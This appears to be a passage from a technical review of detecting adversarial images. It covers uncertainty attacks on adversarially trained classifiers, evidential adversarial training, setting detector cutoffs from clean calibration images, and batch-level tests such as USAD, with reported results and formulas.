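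Standard adversarial training teaches a network to label attacked images correctly but has no objective for uncertainty. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that it still protects the uncertainty score.

Part of their argument is that this training makes networks less confident. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of the first is $z$, and an attack can shift the predicted probability by $\beta$. At the theoretical optimum, the network predicts

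$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the prediction is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573. An overconfidence attack then has to lower the entropy further to make the prediction look certain. Raising the entropy also becomes harder, because entropy peaks at the decision boundary and the training makes the boundary harder to reach.

One study attacked 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, using 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and 8,000 ImageNet images. For each image, it measured the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the models' average spans ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 out of a possible 2.30, excluding one model with a span of 0.15 whose gradients may have misled the attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, they ranged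 from 1.35 to 2.27 out of a possible 6.91.

Models whose labels are hard to change can still have large spans. The CIFAR-10 model with the largest span labelled 63.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model with the smallest reliable span.

Overconfidence attacks also made images from classes that the networks had not learned harder to separate from familiar images. For five of the six models tested, the AUC for this task fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the attacked images usually had lower uncertainty scores than the familiar ones.

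The evidence that adversarial training protects the score is limited. All 23 models had received adversarial training, so the comparison with ordinary networks relies on the 2023 experiments. The overconfidence attack also strengthens whichever label the network already predicts. An attacker who also wants a wrong label has to cross a decision boundary and then lower the uncertainty on the other side, which the study doesn't test. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and that they measured only entropy, not any score based on disagreement between models.

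If clean images had higher entropy, the defender would have to recalculate the cutoff, as with the retrained CLIP model, and a higher cutoff may let more attacked images through.

### Better accuracy with worse ranking

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six existing adversarial training methods under the same conditions. It checked how many attacked images each model labelled correctly and whether the model was more uncertain when it was wrong than when it was right.

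They combine these in one measure. As the cutoff rises, the model answers more images instead of rejecting them. The benchmark plots the share of all images that the model answers wrongly against the share that it answers, and takes the area under the curve, so a lower figure is better. If $e$ is the error rate and AUC is the chance that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, the area is

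$$A = \frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-\text{AUC})$$

The first term comes from the mistakes themselves and would remain even with perfect ranking. The second comes from ranking some mistakes as more certain than correct answers.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, for a large network with basic data augmentation. The last column is calculated from the other two. TRADES penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. IKL-AT, a more recent method, also penalizes these differences but measures them in another way.

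| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Area | AUC for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 97.5% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 12.8% | 93.0% |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 93.2% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.4% | 10.7% | 97.0% |

TRADES labels more attacked images correctly than standard adversarial training, but it ranks its mistakes less well and has a worse area overall. IKL-AT has a similar ranking problem, but its higher accuracy outweighs it in this test. However, when results were averaged over clean and attacked images and four kinds of augmentation, IKL-AT was more accurate than standard training but had a slightly worse area, 8.00% against 7.85%.

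Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training. Like the CLIP retraining of Lu and colleagues, it penalizes differences between the Dirichlet distributions for a clean image and its attacked copy, but it compares the logarithms of their parameters. The attack used in training searches for the image change that disturbs these parameters most. This training limits how far an attack can shift the class probabilities and the total evidence. For instance, if no logarithm moves by more than 0.1, the total evidence changes by at most about 11%.

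In the table, the new method ranks mistakes about as well as standard adversarial training and labels more attacked images correctly. It also has the lowest average area with all four kinds of augmentation.

A cutoff could still work poorly despite the high AUCs. With a different augmentation, three of the strongest earlier methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping the risk of error to 5%. The AUCs also depend on the attack. With a third kind of augmentation, IKL-AT's area rose from 12.1% under AutoAttack to 14.1% under 100-step PGD, although PGD generally fooled the model less often. Assuming its accuracy under PGD was about 60%, its average across augmentations, its AUC fell from about 90% to about 75%. AutoAttack may disrupt the ranking less because its standard program returns an image unaltered when it fails to change the label.

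Neither AutoAttack nor PGD optimizes for a low uncertainty score, so the benchmark doesn't test evidential adversarial training against an attacker who seeks both a wrong label and low uncertainty. Its images are also small, and Sournac and colleagues leave larger networks and datasets to future work.

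## Setting the cutoff from clean images

An attacker can lower the scores of attacked images, but this doesn't affect the scores of ordinary users' images. A defender can therefore choose an acceptable false alarm rate and place the cutoff so that only that share of clean images scores above it. *Feature Squeezing* and the SFAD detector both set their cutoffs this way. Carannante and colleagues use the clean average, which also requires no attacked images but doesn't let the defender choose the false alarm rate.

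### A position in a sorted list

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a rule that works with any score. The defender takes $n$ clean images that played no part in building the detector, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and chooses a false alarm rate $\alpha$. The cutoff is the $k$-th smallest score:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \tau = S_{(k)}$$

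The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and $k$ is a position in the list, not a number of standard deviations. With 999 clean images and $\alpha = 0.01$, $k$ is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the cutoff is the 990th smallest score and nine calibration scores lie above it.

Suppose a new clean image arrives. If all 1,000 images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined list. It exceeds the cutoff only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Tied scores can only reduce that chance. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need to follow a normal distribution or measure uncertainty accurately.

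A 1% rate requires at least 99 clean images. With 98, the formula gives $k = 99$, but the list has no 99th score. The rule then sets the cutoff to infinity, so the alarm never goes off.

The 1% false alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration samples the defender might have drawn, and the cutoff from any one sample has its own rate. With 999 images and no tied scores, that rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 9,999 images, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

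Yun and colleagues used 5,000 clean images to set a cutoff that would flag 5% of clean images, and it flagged 5.58% of another 5,000. Chance can explain the gap, because the calibration and test samples each add an error of about 0.3 percentage points.

Their detector looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Small extra networks, trained on clean images, reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer, and large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. A second score measures how much the network's output changes under slight transformations of the image, compared with how much its internal features change. The detector finds each score's percentile among clean images, converts it to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and adds the squares of the two numbers. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as suspicious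 too, so a score at the 2nd percentile adds as much as one at the 98th.

The defender must train the additional networks, convert the scores and set the cutoff on three separate sets of clean images. The networks would reconstruct their own training images unusually well, so those images would have low scores. A cutoff based on those scores would be too low for new clean images and cause extra false alarms.

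### When clean images change

The guarantee fails if new clean images come from a different source than the calibration sample. In the earlier example, clean scores have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so a 1% false alarm rate puts the cutoff at 0.12. If grainier pictures from a new camera raise every clean score by 0.03, the same cutoff flags about 9% of clean images.

The rate can also change when the camera stays the same. Suppose the alarm flags 15% of clean night-time images and 0.26% of clean daytime ones. If 5% of the images are taken at night, the overall rate is 1%. If that share rises to half, the overall rate rises to 7.6%, even though neither kind of image has changed. The rate for one group of images can also be much higher than 1% when the overall rate is 1%.

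Yun and colleagues found that severe changes in clean images could make a cutoff flag too many of them. Recalibrating on clean images from the new source returned the false alarm rate to 4.50–5.36% for the five changes they tested. A change that lowers the scores is harder to notice because it reduces false alarms. Attacked images from the new source may score lower too, and the old cutoff would then miss more of them.

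### No guarantee of detection

The rule doesn't use attacked images, so it can't guarantee any detection rate. In the worked example, a cutoff of 0.12 flags 1% of clean images, but its detection rate ranges from almost zero to 99.87%, depending on the attack.

Results for Yun and colleagues' detector vary just as widely. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 99.85% against FGSM and 99.99% against AutoAttack. But when an adaptive version of PGD also minimized the detector's score, 77% to 79% of attempts at 8/255 fooled the classifier and evaded detection at a cutoff set for 5% false alarms. The attack did not change the clean images or the cutoff.

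### Features chosen using attacked images

A detector calibrated on clean images can still depend on known attacks, because those attacks may have influenced its score. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* describes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. The paper rules out calibration on attacked images and sets the cutoff using 100 clean images, aiming for a 2% false alarm rate.

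SAEgis inserts a sparse autoencoder into the model. This network learns to reconstruct a layer's activations using only a few of its 32,768 features at a time. SAEgis compares how strongly and how widely each feature responds to attacked and clean images, and keeps the 256 whose average response rises most under attack. An image's score is the average number of these features active in each part of the image, so the attacked images used to choose the features determine what the score measures.

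To test how well this carries over to other attacks, the paper chooses features using SSA-CWA, an older attack, and measures detection on two newer ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The table gives the detection rates. NIPS17 and LLaVA are collections of everyday images.

| Attack and images tested | Features from the same attack, one layer | Features from SSA-CWA, one layer | Features from SSA-CWA, three layers |
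|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, NIPS17 | 95% | 35% | 99% |
| M-Attack, LLaVA | 86% | 58% | 99% |
| M-Attack, medical | 79% | 30% | 90% |
| FOA-Attack, NIPS17 | 95% | 37% | 98% |
| FOA-Attack, LLaVA | 85% | 56% | 98% |
| FOA-Attack, medical | 84% | 28% | 91% |

With one layer, choosing features from the older attack cut the detection rate by 28 to 60 percentage points. Averaging the scores from three layers restored it. However, the researchers had chosen those layers in preliminary tests on FOA-Attack, so that attack wasn't entirely unseen. M-Attack wasn't a fully independent test either, because it activates nearly the same features as FOA-Attack.

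The attack used to choose the features can also affect false alarms. In one test, the researchers used LLaVA images to choose the features and set the cutoff for a 2% false-alarm rate, then applied the one-layer detector to medical images. The published precision and detection rates imply that the detector flagged 41% of clean medical images when its features were chosen using SSA-CWA, but only 1% when they were chosen using M-Attack.

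A sample of 100 clean images is also small for that target. The rule of Yun and colleagues sets the cutoff at the 99th of 100 sorted scores. Even if the new images come from the same source, that cutoff could easily have a false alarm rate anywhere from 0.2% to 5.5%.

### A noise level chosen using attacked scans

Attacks influence a setting in Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector, the amount of random noise it adds to each medical scan. With the two-standard-deviation cutoff described earlier, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked scans and flagged 3.0% of clean ones, averaged over three networks, three datasets and four attacks.

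The noise has to disrupt the attack without changing the network's output much on clean scans. The researchers tried five levels, from 0.01 to 0.05, on the same test images they used to measure detection. A level of 0.03 worked best overall, but the best level for a particular network and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. For DeepFool, which makes smaller changes, the best level was 0.01. The 94.8% average uses the best noise levels, but a defender facing an unknown attack could not choose them this way. Stronger noise also makes clean outputs vary more, which affects the cutoff.

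The test also excluded failed attacks and scans that the network already misclassified. In a separate test on all 624 chest X-rays, one network's detector used a cutoff chosen by hand and flagged 86.1% of attacked scans and 3.0% of clean ones. In the main test, the detector for the same network and dataset detected an average of 99.1% of attacked scans.

The attacks stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, as BIM-A did in Feinman and colleagues' tests. Such images lie close to the decision boundary, where a little noise can easily push them back across it. Images from an attack that continues further might withstand the noise, but the researchers didn't test this.

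### Training for uncertainty under random noise

A defender can also try to make the score respond to a wider range of attacks. In *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) train a network to be uncertain about images with random noise, hoping it will also be uncertain about attacked ones. They start with a trained network and replace its last few layers with 20 copies, which then learn separately. The earlier layers run only once per image, so the method is almost as fast as an ordinary network.

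The uncertainty score measures how much the copies disagree about an image's internal features. If copy $t$ produces features $z_t$ and the average over $T$ copies is $\bar z$, the score is:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \|z_t - \bar z\|^2$$

During training, the researchers add uniform random noise to images and reward the network when two copies of it produce different features for the same noisy image. The reward stops growing once the squared distance between the two sets of features reaches a limit. On ImageNet they set this limit at 0.5, because clean images usually scored below that.

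Measuring disagreement in the features instead of the final probabilities made a large difference. The table gives AUCs on ImageNet. "Softmax variance" is the spread of the class probabilities.

| Network and score | FGSM | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, softmax variance | 0.759 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Dropout, feature variance | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| LiBRe, softmax variance | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 |
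| LiBRe, feature variance | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 |

Most CW and PGD images had lower softmax variance than clean ones. When every copy gives the same wrong class a probability near 1, the probabilities can hardly vary, but the features behind them still can. With feature variance alone, dropout detected CW and PGD images but not FGSM images.

Training on noise closed that gap. It raised the AUC of a simpler Bayesian network, which also measured feature variance, from 0.029 to 0.990 against FGSM. LiBRe's lowest AUC against the ten attacks tested on ImageNet was 0.983.

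Deng and colleagues generated no attacked images for training, but they used the attackers' budget to set the noise level. The attacks could change pixels by up to 16/255, and the training noise on ImageNet ranged from half to twice that amount, so the tests don't show how LiBRe would handle an attack at 1/255. They argue that uniform noise covers every kind of adversarial image. Such noise can produce any change within its limits, but an image has so many pixels that random noise almost never produces the specific pattern an attack finds. High uncertainty about noisy images therefore doesn't guarantee high uncertainty about attacked ones.

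The results are also AUCs, so they don't show how a fixed cutoff would perform. A network trained to be uncertain about noise may flag clean images from a grainy camera, so the clean calibration sample should include such images.

### Less evidence when views disagree

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, change the uncertainty score of an evidential network without retraining it. Their method makes several copies of an image, each slightly transformed in a way that should not change its label, and runs each copy through the network. If the results conflict, the method reduces the total evidence, which raises the uncertainty.

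*Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. One measure, $C_{\text{intra}}$, captures how much the evidence for each class varies between the copies. For each class, it divides the standard deviation of the Dirichlet parameter by its mean, and it then averages the results over the classes. The other measure, $C_{\text{inter}}$, is high when a single copy gives strong evidence for two or more classes. The method combines them as follows:

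$$C = 1 - (1-C_{\text{intra}})(1-C_{\text{inter}}) - \lambda\,(C_{\text{intra}}-C_{\text{inter}})^2$$

It then averages each class's parameter over the copies and multiplies the average by $e^{-\delta C}$. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly an imbalance between the two measures lowers $C$, and $\delta$ controls how strongly conflict reduces the evidence.

Suppose there are two classes and two copies. The first copy gives parameters of 18 and 2, and the second gives 2 and 18. The parameters for each class have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, so $C_{\text{intra}}$ is 0.8. Neither copy strongly supports both classes, so $C_{\text{inter}}$ is close to zero. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, the method multiplies both means by $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45, which reduces their sum from 20 to 9. The uncertainty, which is the number of classes divided by that sum, rises from 0.10 to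 0.22. If both copies had given 18 and 2, the uncertainty would have stayed at about 0.10.

The network abstains when its uncertainty passes a cutoff meant to separate familiar from unfamiliar data. The cutoff does not appear to fix the false alarm rate in advance. An ordinary evidential network trained on MNIST accepted 96.6% of clean digits when the unfamiliar data were pictures of clothing, but 92.7% when they were handwritten letters.

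The table gives the share of images each method accepted when the attack was PGD with an L2 budget. "Averaged" means the method averages the results over the transformed copies without reducing the evidence for conflict.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Clean: ordinary | Clean: averaged | Clean: conflict-aware | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: averaged | Attacked: conflict-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
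| MNIST, clothing | 96.6% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 52.2% | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| MNIST, Japanese characters | 95.4% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 20.9% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 67.3% | 60.5% | 54.7% | 20.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Flowers, weeds | 63.7% | 51.7% | 47.5% | 13.6% | 6.9% | 1.9% |

The conflict-aware method accepted far fewer attacked images, but on CIFAR-10 it also rejected 45% of clean ones, compared with 33% for the ordinary network. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a stricter effective cutoff. Comparing the methods at the same false alarm rate would be fairer.

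Averaging over the copies accounted for most of the improvement in most of these tests, although the researchers emphasize reducing evidence when the copies conflict. Reducing the evidence made a bigger difference on the flower images.

Some researchers doubt that an evidential network's total evidence measures uncertainty at all. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude that when such networks work well in practice, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. This matters less for an alarm whose cutoff is set by ranking the scores of clean images, because it can use any score that tends to be higher for attacked images, even if the score's values have no reliable meaning.

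### Testing batches of images

Attacked images that are hard to detect individually may still be detectable as a group. *USAD* compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the two statistics mentioned earlier. One compares how widely the images' features spread, and the other compares how the features respond to small random noise. Before combining the two statistics, USAD measures how they vary together on clean images, so that it doesn't count the same information twice.

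To set the cutoff, USAD pools the reference images and the batch, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the combined statistic. It repeats this many times. For a 5% false alarm rate, the cutoff is the value that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the actual grouping is one of many equally likely ones, so the chance of a false alarm is at most about 5%. This is the same exchangeability argument as for single images.

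However, the 5% limit on false alarms applies to batches. A system that tests 1,000 clean batches a day can expect up to 50 false alarms, and the defender has to inspect the whole batch each time.

The cutoff is set without attacked images, so every attack is unseen at that stage. With batches of 50 attacked images, USAD detected nearly every batch from FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack at budgets of 4/255 or more. With batches of ten images attacked by PGD at 4/255, it detected every batch, while an earlier batch test detected 29%. An adaptive attack reduced USAD's detection rate to 82% for batches of ten, but the rate was 99.8% for batches of 20.

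These batches contained only attacked images. A real batch would probably contain mostly clean ones, which would weaken the signal. The table shows the share of 50-image batches that each test flagged under PGD attacks at 4/255.

| Attacked images in the batch | USAD | Feature spread only | Response to noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 35.6% |
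| 20 | 90.0% | 99.8% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 77.8% | 6.6% |
| 0 | 3.8% | 6.0% | 5.6% |

The noise statistic weakens quickly as the share of attacked images falls, because it is the squared distance between two averages. If a fraction $p$ of the images are attacked, the batch average moves only $p$ of the way from the clean average to the attacked one, so the squared distance shrinks to $p^2$ of its full value. With 10 attacked images out of 50, that is 4%. The noise statistic then seems to add little useful information, and the spread statistic works better alone than combined with it.

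An attacker who sends one attacked image among many ordinary ones may go unnoticed. Larger batches can help, but the defender has to wait longer to collect them and inspect more images after each alarm.

USAD tests whether two groups of images differ, so a changed camera can trigger it as well as an attack. Consecutive video frames could also cause false alarms, since 50 nearly identical images have much less variety than a broad reference set. For such data, the defender would need to compare each batch with reference batches collected in the same way.

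### Clean and attacked calibration compared

The table compares the rank rule for clean images with cutoffs based on attacked images.

| | Clean calibration | Attack calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Trusted clean images from the system's normal use, which had no role in building the score | Successful attacked images from each chosen attack and setting, plus clean images to measure false alarms |
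| What is guaranteed | An average false alarm rate no higher than the chosen one, for any distribution of scores | For a quantile, approximately the chosen detection rate against the sampled attacks; a mean-minus-k cutoff usually needs a further assumption about the scores' distribution |
| What is not guaranteed | Any detection rate, even for a well-known attack | Any false alarm rate, or any detection rate for unseen attacks |
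| What makes it fail | A new camera, a different mix of images, or a changed network | A new attack, a changed attack setting, or a changed network |

A defender can calculate both cutoffs and compare them. In the worked example, a false alarm rate of at most 1% requires a cutoff of at least 0.12, while catching 97.7% of the known attack requires a cutoff of at most 0.18. Any cutoff from 0.12 to 0.18 meets both targets. The second attack requires a cutoff of at most 0.02, so no cutoff meets both targets for that attack.
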